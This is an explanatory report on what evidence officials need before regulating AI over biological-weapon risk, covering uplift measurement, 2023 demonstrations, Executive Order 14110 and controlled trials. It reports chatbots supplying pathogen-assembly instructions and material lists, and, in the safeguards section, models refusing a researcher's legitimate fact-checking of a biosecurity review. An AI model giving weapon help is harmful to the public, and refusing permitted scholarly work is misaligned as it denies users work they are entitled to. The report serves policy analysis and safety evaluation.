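# What evidence should officials require before regulating AI on biological risk?

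## What is an AI biorisk claim, and what could officials do about it?

An AI biorisk claim is a claim that artificial intelligence makes it easier for someone to cause harm with a disease-causing organism or a biological toxin. Most concern large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Others concern biological design tools, specialist programs that predict the structure of proteins or propose new ones. US officials first acted on such claims in 2023. The Department of Homeland Security warned in 2024 that AI could help malicious actors conceive and carry out biological attacks. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has since called biology "the area I'm most worried about". Both statements appear in the Belfer Center's *Deterrence by Resilience* (2026), a Harvard report on biological threats.

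Biological attacks are very rare. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, an article from early 2026, Steph Batalis of Georgetown University puts the number in all of history at less than a couple of dozen. Batalis argues that this is too few to show whether lack of knowledge is what holds people back. The United States alone produces nearly 10,000 new PhDs in the biological and biomedical sciences every year, yet the deadliest biological attack in its modern history, in 2001, killed five people. People with the skill to carry out an attack seldom want to, and the worry is that AI could supply that skill to the people who do, most of whom lack it. The worry is serious because disease can do damage on a scale that few other weapons can. COVID-19, whatever its origin, caused at least 7 million reported deaths.

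A person would have to go through five broad stages to cause biological harm: intent, knowledge, materials, laboratory work and release. A chatbot bears most directly on knowledge. SecureBio is a non-profit that tests AI models for biological risk. Its 2026 essay, *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*, contrasts biology, where somebody still has to do physical work, with hacking, where a model can do the whole job inside a computer. SecureBio therefore expects a spectrum of more and less help rather than a single line at which a model becomes dangerous.

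### Three different claims

The mildest claim is that a model has dangerous knowledge. Researchers check this with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions used to score models, often against human experts. According to Transformer, the leading models were already close to perfect on multiple-choice biology tests in 2023. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of troubleshooting questions meant to test know-how that people usually gain through practice. Nobody in the study tried to use the answers, so the score describes only the model.

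A stronger claim is that the model makes a person more capable. Testing this requires having people attempt the same task, some with the model and some without. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of rules for such studies, draws the same distinction between benchmarks, which assess a model's output, and randomised trials, which measure how access to AI affects human performance.

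A model can answer hard laboratory questions well and still leave a beginner unable to do the work. The non-profit Active Site gave 153 novices five laboratory tasks, with help from either a mid-2025 model or the internet without AI. Only 5% to 7% of each group completed the three core tasks, and Transformer reports that the models did not significantly help. A likely reason, given by scientists at Los Alamos National Laboratory in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), is that an untrained person in biology often lacks skill rather than knowledge.

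A government most wants to know whether the model raises the chance of an attack, and a trial provides only part of the answer. The answer also depends on how many people want to attack, whether they could get past the other stages, and whether the police would stop them first. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report for the research group GovAI, argues that officials need an explicit way to convert test results into estimates of risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, identifies this conversion as the main gap in the evidence on biological and chemical risk. Turner (2026), in *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, announced a review mostly devoted to the difference between evaluation scores and real-world risk. Anthropic acknowledged the same problem with its own Claude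 Opus 4.6 model, writing that it was "not sure how uplift measured on an evaluation translates into real world uplift".

One document often contains more than one of these claims, and an official could accept one while doubting another. In June 2026 Anthropic published a system card, the technical document that accompanies a new model, for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. According to the Belfer Center, the company judged that the models could "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use biological or chemical weapons. That is a claim about people's ability. For novel weapons, the company rated the remaining catastrophic risk "low, but higher than for any previous model", which is a claim about the chance of harm.

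Some statements about AI biorisk are weaker than they seem. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons. The companies had not found that the models gave such help. Being unable to rule it out may be a good reason for caution, but it is weaker evidence than a positive result.

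### Uplift and its two measures

Uplift is how much more a person can do with an AI system than without it. What they can do without it is the baseline. The Belfer Center counts internet searches, textbooks and the person's own expertise as available without AI, so a model that repeats what a search engine would have found gives no uplift, even if its answer looks alarming. A person can attempt a task for the first time only once, so researchers compare two similar groups, one with AI and one without, ideally assigning people to them at random.

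Suppose 200 beginners try to bake a difficult loaf. Half may use the web, and 30 of those 100 succeed. The other half have an AI model, and 36 of those 100 succeed. There are two ways to express the uplift:

- as a difference, 36% − 30% = 6 percentage points;
- as a ratio, 36% ÷ 30% = 1.2.

The difference is the number of extra people who can now succeed, here six for every hundred who try. The ratio shows how much the pool of able people has grown, here by a fifth. Either figure can mislead on its own. If success had risen from 5 in 100 to 6 in 100, the ratio would still be 1.2, but only one more baker in 100 would have succeeded. The Belfer Center cites a 2026 trial in which novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with the internet only. That ratio would fit a rise from 5% to 21% or from 20% to 83%. Sample size also matters. With 100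 bakers in each group, luck alone could easily produce a 6-point gap, because the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 7 points below zero to 19 above.

Most biorisk trials use an internet-only baseline, meaning the comparison group has ordinary web search but no AI model. This is getting harder to arrange. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI, warns that search engines now build in AI and that AI generates some of the text they find. If the web-only group reads instructions that a model wrote, the measured gap between the groups shrinks even though the model being tested is as useful as ever.

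Organisations also use the word "uplift" in different ways. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* reports that the research institute RAND applies it to any gain in human performance from AI, while the UK's AI Safety Institute ties it to harmful tasks and bad actors. Anthropic's usage is close to the AI Safety Institute's but doesn't define a method. OpenAI has used the word for the change from one model version to the next, which leaves out any comparison with using the web. An official who compares two "uplift" figures may therefore be comparing quantities that have little in common.

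The baker's skill also matters. Novices have little or no relevant laboratory training, and experts have doctoral-level training or equivalent practice, though studies define the groups differently. If 95 of 100 professional bakers succeed with the web alone, AI can add at most 5 percentage points to their success rate. It might still help them work faster or attempt a harder loaf, but a trial that counted only finished loaves would miss both. Biosecurity researchers use the shorthand that language models "raise the floor" for novices, while biological design tools "raise the ceiling" for experts. In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, Righetti, Lukosiute and Black trace it to 2023 and add that more capable AI agents are blurring the division.

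Finally, studies differ in how much of the process they test. Some test an information step, which is a single piece of knowledge or planning. Others provide end-to-end evidence, which shows that someone completed the whole process. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, recommends that evaluators measure each part separately, from finding information through planning and troubleshooting to physical work and recovery from failure. It also cautions against directly comparing uplift estimates from written tests with those from laboratories. End-to-end evidence on weapons is scarce because studies of how AI affects actual weapons development are expensive, and law and ethics limit what researchers may try.

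### What officials can do

The measures open to a government run, very roughly, from cheap to costly.

Funding studies is the least burdensome option. Laboratory trials are slow and expensive compared with other research, but they don't restrict anyone's use of AI. Reporting duties are the next step up, and require developers to tell officials what they tested and what they found. Companies now publish biological and chemical test results in varying detail, or withhold them as too sensitive. SecureBio proposes going further by requiring independent biological testing of any model the government buys or deploys, with some protection from liability for developers who submit to tests and fix the problems testers find.

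DNA synthesis screening puts the duty on makers of synthetic genetic material, who check what each customer has ordered and who the customer is. Screening works at the materials stage, so it does some good whether or not AI adds to the danger. It has wide support. According to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter in June 2026 supporting a legal requirement to screen, as did leaders of American DNA manufacturers. The paper is from FAI, a think tank that helped to organise the letter.

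The White House issued a new DNA screening policy on 5 November 2026, which takes full effect in October 2027. Scientists with federal life-science funding will have to buy DNA from certified suppliers, which must screen orders, verify customers and report suspicious requests. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, welcomes the policy in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* but notes that it does not bind privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. NTI wants Congress to merge two pending bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, into one law that covers every supplier.

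Required safeguards are more burdensome because they also restrict people doing legitimate work. A government can make developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, filter what the models produce, or reserve the strongest biological functions for verified users. In one small example of the burden, Turner, a data scientist at the University of Virginia with about 15 years in and around biodefence, tried to use AI agents to check the facts in the biosecurity review. Nearly every model refused, so Turner went back to checking by hand. Restrictions on biological data involve similar trade-offs. Interviewed by Caitlin Owens of the news site Axios for *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), Steph Guerra of RAND favoured tiers of access that would keep the most sensitive datasets open to legitimate scientists.

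Limits on release are among the most burdensome measures. The United States imposed one in 2026, over hacking rather than biology. When Anthropic released Claude Fable to the public, officials feared that users could get around its safeguards. According to SecureBio, the Commerce Department reportedly gave the company 90 minutes to bar foreign nationals, and Anthropic responded by withdrawing the model worldwide. The department has since lifted the restriction but keeps the right to reimpose it. A government can lift and reimpose a limit like this only when the developer runs the model on its own computers. If the developer instead publishes the model's parameters for anyone to download, making it an open-weight model, no one can recall it, so a limit has to come before publication.

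Governments can combine these measures, and some useful ones barely involve AI. The RAND report that Owens describes, whose lead author is Guerra, lists nine measures, including better public health preparedness. The reasoning is that an attack is less tempting if it is likely to fail. Guerra told Owens that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed", so RAND is asking governments to prepare in advance.

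### Two ways to be wrong

Officials deciding how to respond to a biorisk claim risk either acting on a false alarm or failing to act on a real threat. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this as an "evidence dilemma" in which early action may introduce ineffective or even harmful measures, while waiting for conclusive proof may leave society exposed.

The harm from a false alarm depends on the measure officials take. An unnecessary study wastes a research budget, while an unnecessary limit on release keeps a useful tool from doctors and biologists. Much of that second loss is hard to see because nobody can identify the discoveries it delayed. Failing to act on a correct warning might do no harm for years and then lead to a great many deaths. To compare the two errors, officials would have to multiply each loss by its probability, and for biological attacks both numbers are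 highly uncertain.

Another drawback of waiting is that evidence about AI goes out of date. A study that RAND ran in 2023 found no statistically significant difference between attack plans that teams wrote with language models and those written without them. The Belfer Center considers that finding important but dated, because models have since become far more capable. Officials who wait for a conclusive trial may get results for a model that few people still use.

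The evidence bar is the strength of evidence officials require before they adopt a given measure. Where to set it depends partly on the kind of study behind a claim, such as a demonstration with no comparison group, a benchmark or a controlled trial. It also depends on how much of the path from intent to release the study covered and whose ability it measured, because helping a beginner poses different dangers from helping a trained virologist. The hardest question is how far officials should lower the bar because the harm, even if unlikely, could be catastrophic.

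## What evidence did US officials have when they acted in 2023?

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, the first broad US order on AI safety, on 30 October 2023. By then, the public case that chatbots could help someone make a biological weapon rested on uncontrolled demonstrations, which showed what an AI system said or did without a comparison group. Officials had seen a box of test tubes, a short paper about a university class and a company's summary of its own private research. Nobody had yet run a large study comparing people who used a chatbot with people who used only the web.

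### A box of test tubes

In 2023 Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector who led the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific, went to the White House to brief officials on how AI could teach people to make dangerous viruses. *How to solve AI biosecurity*, an online essay on the history of biological weapons, dates the visit to the spring. Casagrande brought a small black box. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington’s Latest Security Obsession* (2024), it held a dozen test tubes of ingredients that could have caused a pandemic if someone had assembled them correctly, and a chatbot had supplied the recipe.

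Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had helped prepare the demonstration. According to a New York Times investigation, which ran in Malaysia as The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026), Esvelt asked ChatGPT to help him assemble a pathogen that could cause mass death, and it gave accurate instructions, including which materials to buy. He put the unassembled pieces into the tubes, and a colleague carried them to the meeting.

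The demonstration established that a chatbot sold to the public would answer such a request, and that the answer was good enough to use as a shopping list. But Esvelt was an expert who knew what to ask, could tell a right answer from a wrong one, and could presumably have written the list himself. Officials would have needed to compare what the same beginner could do with ChatGPT and with a search engine. The full tubes also showed that a scientist at a leading university could obtain the ingredients. If that was a weakness, it was in how companies sell genetic material, and it would have existed without chatbots.

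### An hour in a classroom

The next piece of evidence did involve beginners. *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023) described an exercise in an MIT course called "Safeguarding the Future". Esvelt conceived the study and drafted the paper, which appeared in June. Three groups of three or four students and instructors with no graduate training in the sciences had one hour to find out whether chatbots could help a non-expert cause a pandemic. Each group shared one computer, with access to GPT-4 (up to 25 questions), GPT-3.5, Bing, Bard and several open-source models.

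At the end of the hour, the groups reported that the chatbots had suggested candidate pathogens, outlined how scientists obtain them, and answered questions about acquiring materials. The chatbots mostly gave this help freely, so Soice and colleagues concluded that the usual method of training models to refuse harmful requests was inadequate. In the abstract, they go much further and predict that once scientists credibly identify a virus able to cause a pandemic, language models will make it widely accessible, even to people with little laboratory experience.

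The body of the paper is more cautious. It concedes that chatbots could not yet walk non-experts through reliably causing a pandemic, "and certainly not in the course of an hour". Nobody did any laboratory work. The methods section calls the study a "qualitative classroom exercise", without pre-registration, repeated prompts or detailed records. The students had also heard experts discuss deliberate pandemics earlier in the course, so they started out knowing more than a typical member of the public.

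No group worked without chatbots. The students could also use search engines on their own devices, so the exercise cannot show which information came from the chatbots and which came from searches.

Adding a comparison group of the same size would not have helped much. Suppose the instructors had run three more groups with the web but no chatbot, and all three chatbot groups succeeded while all three web groups failed. Six groups could not show a larger difference. But if three of the six were going to succeed whatever tools they had, there are 20 equally likely ways to choose which three, so chance alone would put all of them on the chatbot side one time in 20.

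In autumn 2023, Gopal and colleagues, some of them from the same team, ran a similar exercise with an open-weight model, again without a group that used only the web.

### Anthropic's private findings

Anthropic had been doing more thorough work, most of which it kept private. Its *Frontier Threats Red Teaming for AI Safety*, a summary from July 2023, described more than 150 hours of red teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its faults) with biosecurity experts over six months. The experts used a version of the model without the monitoring that protects the public one, and found that leading models could sometimes produce "sophisticated, accurate, useful, and detailed knowledge at an expert level". Anthropic judged that a model without safeguards could help a bad actor more than the internet alone, and thought this effect was "likely small today, but growing relatively fast".

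Details of the method came out only in December, after the order, when *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific* (Casagrande, 2023) described it to a Senate forum. Gryphon had worked with AI developers since February. Its staff, who had advanced degrees in virology or microbiology, wrote several dozen questions covering the technical path to a weapon and asked the models each one at least ten times. The models often made mistakes or invented answers, but they answered almost every question accurately at least some of the time, and a few critical ones nearly always.

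"At least some of the time" is an easy standard to meet. If a model has a 30% chance of answering a question correctly, the chance of at least one correct answer in ten tries is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. Gryphon's virologists could recognise the good answer among the bad ones, but a beginner might not.

Gryphon made one real comparison, between newer and older models. With the developers' help, it tested versions that simulated how models had performed several months or a year earlier, asking more than a dozen questions 10,000 times. The simulated older versions did significantly worse. Casagrande wrote that if Gryphon had run its study a year earlier, it would probably have concluded that the risk was low, and that a year later models able to aid misuse might already be on the market. This is the best evidence from 2023 for the claim that the danger was growing. But the comparison measured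 the accuracy of answers, and a more accurate answer may still give a user nothing that a textbook would not.

Casagrande acknowledged that the red teaming could not determine whether the knowledge was enough to enable anyone, or whether a language model was a better source of it than a search engine "or even a library". An early comparison that RAND ran with Gryphon had used too few teams to support firm conclusions. In the statement, Casagrande called the lack of a sufficiently large comparison a major shortcoming of the work to that point.

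Senators had heard a more urgent warning on 25 July, when Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, told a Judiciary subcommittee that some steps towards biological harm need knowledge "that cannot be found on Google or in textbooks". He said current models could supply some of it, "incompletely and unreliably". His main warning was a forecast that relied on a "straightforward extrapolation" to the systems expected in two to three years. It suggested a substantial risk that AI would fill in all the missing pieces unless developers added safeguards.

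The remark about Google is a claim about what people can find without a model. If those steps depend on knowledge that nobody can look up, a model that supplies it adds something. Testing the claim would require having people search for the same information without a model, and Anthropic reported no such test. Amodei gave the findings "at a very coarse level of detail" and offered senators private briefings. He said the officials and research institutes the company had already briefed "all" found the results disquieting. Officials may therefore have seen better evidence than the public did, but outsiders had no way to check.

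Amodei also asked for more than the order would deliver. In his testimony, he recommended tighter security for chips and AI models, tests that new models must pass before release, and public money for the science of testing, which he described as "in its infancy". He accepted that such tests might slow AI development substantially. As the head of a company that sells AI, Amodei had a commercial interest in the rules, although his proposal would have bound Anthropic too.

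### What the order required

The full text of the order is in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Five of its provisions relate most directly to biology.

| Provision | What it required |
|---|---|
| Homeland Security study | Within 180 days, assess how AI could help people develop or produce chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and recommend any rules on training, publishing or using models |
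| National Academies study | Within 120 days, the Defense Department was to commission the country's main scientific advisory body to study how AI could raise or reduce biological risk, including the risk from models trained on biological data |
| Reporting by developers | Give the Commerce Department continuing information on the training and security of the most powerful models, and the results of safety tests |
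| DNA synthesis screening | Within 180 days, the White House science office was to write a screening framework; within another 180, agencies funding life-science research were to make buying from suppliers that follow it a condition of their grants |
| Open-weight models | Within 270 days, consult the public on risks and benefits, and report to the president |

The order did not ban any model or require any model to pass a test. Two of the five provisions called for studies and a third called for a consultation, which is a reasonable response when officials know their evidence is incomplete. The order also directed the Energy Department to build tools that could assess "near-term extrapolations" of what AI systems can do. This fits Amodei's argument in July that policy should aim at where the technology would be in two or three years.

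The reporting rules applied to "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general-purpose models that perform well, or that someone could easily modify to perform well, at tasks posing a serious security risk. The definition's first example is a model that substantially lowers the barrier for "non-experts to design, synthesize, acquire, or use" chemical, biological, radiological, or nuclear weapons. A model with safeguards still counted. Until the government issued its own testing guidance, developers also had to report any tests they had run on whether their models lowered the barrier to biological weapons for non-state actors.

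Because nobody could yet measure that barrier, the order used computing power as a temporary stand-in. Developers had to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the additions and multiplications performed during training. For a model trained mainly on biological sequences, such as the genetic code of organisms, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. The order also required reports on computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations a second. Running at its theoretical maximum, a cluster of that size would reach the general threshold in about eleven and a half days and the biological one in less than 17 minutes.

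### Which provisions came from the demonstrations

The order cites no studies, so any evidence of a link to the demonstrations has to come from its wording, its timing and news reports. The New York Times reported that officials were shown the test tubes, but it did not say that this led to any particular clause.

The emphasis on non-experts and non-state actors is the closest match, because it reflects the same worry that the MIT class set out to test and Amodei took to the Senate. But senators had heard similar concerns before either. As Amodei noted, Jason Matheny, the chief executive of RAND, raised them in Senate testimony on 8 March 2023, three months before the classroom paper appeared.

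RAND is also the most visible source of the reporting rules. In September 2024 the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) wrote to Matheny demanding an account of RAND's part in the order. The letter is openly partisan, and much of it is about alleged censorship by the Biden administration. But it cites Politico's reporting that RAND staff gave the White House substantial written drafts and were particularly involved in section 4, which contains all five provisions in the table. A RAND spokesperson described the contribution more modestly, as initial recommendations for some provisions. According to the letter, the order also adopted all six recommendations a senior RAND official had made to Congress in September 2023, the month before Biden signed it.

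Matheny was also one of five members of the trust that oversees Anthropic, as the Senate Commerce Committee letter points out. Some of the sources officials heard from in 2023 were therefore connected, and officials should not have treated them as fully independent confirmation. The connection does not show that either organisation was wrong.

The demonstrations contributed little to the lower threshold for biological models, because Esvelt, the MIT students and the Gryphon experts all tested chatbots, while the 10²³ threshold covers specialist models trained on biological sequences. The argument for treating the two separately came from analysis. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, a June 2023 paper, distinguishes them and associates chatbots with wider access to existing abilities. It reports no experiments and describes the risks as still largely speculative. The strictest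 threshold in the order therefore had the least direct evidence behind it, although crossing it triggered only a duty to report.

DNA synthesis screening had by far the oldest support. According to *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, biosecurity experts, including a federal advisory board, had recommended compulsory screening for decades. The Department of Health and Human Services published a voluntary framework in 2010 and updated it in 2023. Most commercial suppliers already screened their orders, but none had to. Under the executive order, scientists who wanted federal money would have to buy from suppliers that screened.

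The order justifies screening partly by citing a risk of misuse that AI's capabilities "could" substantially increase. Soice and colleagues had also called for universal screening. Their demonstration may have made screening more urgent, but an official who dismissed every chatbot study of 2023 would still have had a good case for it. The screening provision also proved the most durable. President Trump revoked the order, but according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, a later executive order renewed the link between screening and federal funding.

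### The argument over citations

Three days after Biden signed the order, the pseudonymous blogger 1a3orn (2023) published *Propaganda or Science*, a long attack on the evidence. 1a3orn followed every citation on biological risk in one influential policy paper, *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* from the research group GovAI, to see what evidence the citations led to.

1a3orn proposed that any argument for restricting open models on biological grounds should show that the model provides information people cannot easily get elsewhere, and that a lack of this information is a real obstacle to making a weapon. If knowledge is 0.1% of the difficulty and practical work is the rest, a perfect tutor removes only the 0.1%. 1a3orn compared this with nuclear weapons, where governments control uranium rather than physics textbooks.

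The citations did badly by this standard. Some were background papers on what AI can do in chemistry. Others led to Anthropic's statements, which 1a3orn considered the best of the evidence but which gave conclusions without data. Anthropic had not reported, for example, whether the experts had also spent 150 hours searching the internet. The scientific citations looked like several sources but led back to one MIT classroom exercise by Soice and colleagues, with about a dozen participants. The GovAI paper cited that exercise directly and also cited *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, which itself cites the exercise.

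1a3orn was right that later papers dropped the reservations in the work they cited, and this is the most useful part of the critique for an official. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* had left open how much better chatbots were than search engines at teaching such topics, and Soice and colleagues had disclosed that theirs was a classroom exercise. According to 1a3orn, one survey of catastrophic AI risks cited the exercise to support the unqualified claim that chatbots can provide step-by-step instructions for making the deadliest known pathogens.

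Other parts of the critique are weaker. 1a3orn described the GovAI paper as arguing for a ban on powerful open models, but commenters pointed to a footnote in which its authors explicitly do not claim that existing models are too risky. The authors ask developers to assess each model and hold it back if the risks outweigh the benefits. 1a3orn also reported finding most of the alarming classroom material with "a handful of Google searches". This was another uncontrolled demonstration, and 1a3orn, unlike a beginner, had already read the paper and knew what to look for.

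1a3orn also noted in the post that one charity, Open Philanthropy, had funded much of the chain of research, and suggested that it might have got the science it wanted. Common funding is a good reason to examine the work more closely, but a missing comparison group is an equally serious flaw whoever funds the research.

Two members of the team behind the autumn paper on open-weight models replied in online comments. One, who was not speaking for the whole team, agreed that a group using only Google would have made the study substantially more rigorous, an option the team had considered and rejected. This person also accepted that the paper did not show that current open models significantly increased the risk from non-experts. The other said that the central claim had never been about current models. Both worried that future models would make fewer mistakes and work like a cheap expert tutor.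 One of them asked sceptics whether they would also bet that language models would have roughly no effect on ordinary biological research over the next three to ten years.

That is a fair challenge, because much of the knowledge that helps someone develop a vaccine also helps someone do harm. But it does not address 1a3orn's second condition, since a brilliant tutor makes little difference to someone whose main problem is a lack of laboratory skill. 1a3orn also objected that the experiment did not support a claim about the future. To illustrate this, 1a3orn replaced language models with "Google search" in the paper's own defence, and the result read like a case for banning search engines. 1a3orn later conceded having paid too little attention to the difference between current and future models, but maintained that policy papers made claims about the distant future and then recommended action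 now.

### What a demonstration can and cannot prove

Calculating uplift requires the success rate with AI and the success rate without it, and a demonstration provides only the first. Suppose, generously, that all three MIT groups succeeded at their information task, which would be a 100% success rate with chatbots. The uplift would be zero if every group would also have succeeded with a search engine, and 100 percentage points if none would have. The exercise is consistent with any uplift in that range.

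A failed demonstration can be more informative than a successful one. If capable people try hard with a model and get nowhere, the model cannot have raised their success rate. 1a3orn therefore overstated the case in arguing that nothing in the chain of research, apart from Anthropic's unseen data, could have produced a reassuring answer. The MIT groups could have reported that the chatbots were useless, and Gryphon would probably have reported low risk a year earlier. Demonstrations work reasonably well as a cheap first check, because only the models that pass need an expensive comparative trial for the time being.

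A single transcript is also enough to disprove a developer's claim that its model will not discuss a dangerous subject. Whether that failure matters depends, again, on what the user could have found without the model.

The relevant evidence for a forecast like Amodei's is a trend, such as the one in Gryphon's comparison of older and newer models. His two-to-three-year window ended in July 2026, and so far the forecast has been more accurate about what models would know than about how much they would help people. By 2025, models had overtaken most expert virologists on troubleshooting questions, but those in the Active Site trial did not significantly help novices in a real laboratory. In June 2026, just before the window ended, Anthropic judged that its new models could help people with basic technical training. However, that is a developer's view of its own product, and it is still some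 way short of a finding that AI fills in "all the missing pieces".

### Demonstrations since 2023

Scientists have continued to produce this kind of evidence. In April 2026 the New York Times reported on more than a dozen conversations in which chatbots discussed biological attacks. Esvelt supplied some of them. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist hired by an AI company to test a product before release, described another, but he could not name the chatbot because of a confidentiality agreement.

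The newspaper showed the transcripts to seven experts in virology and biosecurity, which is more checking than the 2023 demonstrations received in public. One called some of the material "remarkably creative and realistic". Another thought some of it could help skilled biologists, whereas a recurring concern in the 2023 debate was about beginners. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI replied that the conversations lacked enough detail to let someone cause harm. The Star reported that Alexandra Sanderford of Anthropic said there was "an enormous difference" between plausible text and what a person would need to act.

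Relman's account goes beyond the earlier demonstrations because he said the chatbot was answering questions he "hadn't thought to ask". A search engine returns what a person looks for, so a model that produces useful ideas the user didn't ask for could give even an expert something the web does not. But this is one scientist's impression of one conversation. To find out whether people get further with a chatbot, researchers have to give the same task to a second group that has only the web.

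## What does comparison with an internet-only group show?

Four controlled uplift trials on biological risk have compared people who had an AI model with people who had only the web. Participants worked only on paper or on screen, and the results conflict. RAND found no significant difference between attack plans written with and without chatbots. Anthropic found that people with its best model scored two and a half times as high as people with only the web. Scale AI, which supplies data and testing to AI developers, worked with SecureBio and found a large gain for novices on hard biology questions. Amazon then ran by far the largest of the four trials and found no material uplift in biology.

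Companies seldom run trials like these. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, looked for them at seven developers. Its *Human uplift trials* (2025) credits only Anthropic with one, though OpenAI had tested an older model this way in 2024.

### How a control group isolates the effect of AI

People vary widely in talent, patience and background. If the keenest volunteers chose to use AI, their work would probably be better whether or not the AI helped. Random assignment avoids this by letting chance decide who gets the model. Ability and other advantages, including ones the researchers didn't think to measure, then tend to be spread across both groups. The larger the groups are, the more similar they tend to be.

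Chance can still put more of the able participants in one group. Researchers allow for this with a p-value, which is the probability of a gap between the groups at least as large as the one observed if AI made no difference. By convention, they call a result statistically significant when that probability is below 5%.

The two groups also need the same task and the same amount of time. If the AI group gets an extra day, the trial measures the combined effect of the AI and the extra time. Experts who know that a chatbot helped write a plan may score it higher or lower for that reason, so careful researchers don't tell graders which group each plan came from. They can't hide the groups from participants, who know whether they are using a chatbot.

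### Two planning trials with opposite results

RAND's exercise was the first sizeable comparison. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) asked 15 teams of three researchers to play malicious groups and write a plan for a biological attack. The main comparison used 12 of the teams, three for each of four fictional scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the web, while the other two each also had one of two unnamed chatbots from summer 2023. The teams had seven weeks, and each member could spend up to 80 hours.

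Four biology experts and four security experts scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). The researchers multiplied the biology score by the security score and took the square root, which penalises a plan that is weak on either side. A plan that scores 5 and 1 gets 2.2, while one that scores 3 on both gets 3.

The web-only teams' plans scored 3.52 on average, and the chatbot teams' plans scored 3.30. The p-value for that 0.22-point gap was 0.64, so chance alone would produce a gap at least as large about 64 times in 100. No plan scored in the range that the researchers labelled satisfactory. They concluded that the models of summer 2023 could not usefully assist in planning a biological attack.

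The study was too small to settle much. The main comparison involved 36 people but produced only 12 plans, and Mouton and colleagues estimated that it could have detected a difference of about one point. Their figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2 points worse with a chatbot to about 0.8 points better. Who was on a team seemed to matter more than whether it had AI. Of three extra teams that all had chatbots, two had little background in biology or AI, and they came last and third from last of the 15. The other team, whose members knew chatbots well, came first, although fewer experts graded its plan and those experts skipped a discussion that had lowered the other teams' scores.

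RAND paid for the work from donations and its own income, and AI companies provided access to the models. Gryphon Scientific helped design and run the exercise and supplied 18 of the 45 participants. Four of the eight graders came from RAND or Gryphon, and the researchers do not mention hiding from the graders which teams had used AI.

The chatbots also refused to answer many questions. Members of several teams told the researchers that they went back to ordinary searching because one of the models was unhelpful. The trial therefore measured how much help people got from a chatbot with its safeguards on, which may be much less than the model could have given without them.

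Walsh (2024), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, quotes RAND as concluding that "large language models do not increase the risk of a biological weapons attack". The full report's claim is narrower and more careful. Its authors write that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk".

Anthropic used a similar planning task to test Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which it released in May 2025. It hired participants through two contracting firms and gave them up to two days to complete the task. One group had basic internet resources, and the others also had a version of Claude with its safeguards removed. Each group had only 8 to 10 people. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric.

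Participants with only internet access scored 25% on average, compared with 42% for those with Sonnet 4 and 63% for those with Opus 4. Anthropic reports these two results as 1.70 and 2.53 times the internet-only score. Every participant's plan still contained at least one critical failure.

With groups this small, chance differences in the control group's average can change the ratio a lot. Anthropic gives that average as 25%, plus or minus 13 points. If the true figure were 20%, the Opus 4 score would be 3.15 times as high, and if it were 30%, the ratio would be 2.1. The company had decided that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk. A five-point drop in the control average would therefore push the result above the 2.8 threshold.

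In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) object that Anthropic did not explain where those two lines came from. They point out that five times a control score of 25% would be 125%, which is impossible if the rubric stops at 100%. Anthropic has not published the rubric, so outsiders cannot check whether it does. It also did not state in its account of the trial whether it assigned people at random or whether Deloitte's graders knew who had used Claude. Ho and Berg note that a company that tests its own product has a reason to find little danger in it. The finding Anthropic reported was bad for business, which makes that particular bias less likely here.

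Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) attributes the contrast with RAND's result to better models, which probably explain much of it. Under the same rubric, Anthropic's earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 had scored only 1.53 times the control figure, so the measured help grew with each stronger model. But Anthropic also removed the safeguards that had frustrated RAND's teams, and it allowed two days where RAND had allowed up to 80 hours a person. One RAND team said its chatbot "just saves time". If saving time is the main benefit, a test with a short deadline will show a gain that may not appear with a longer deadline, when people searching the web have time to catch up.

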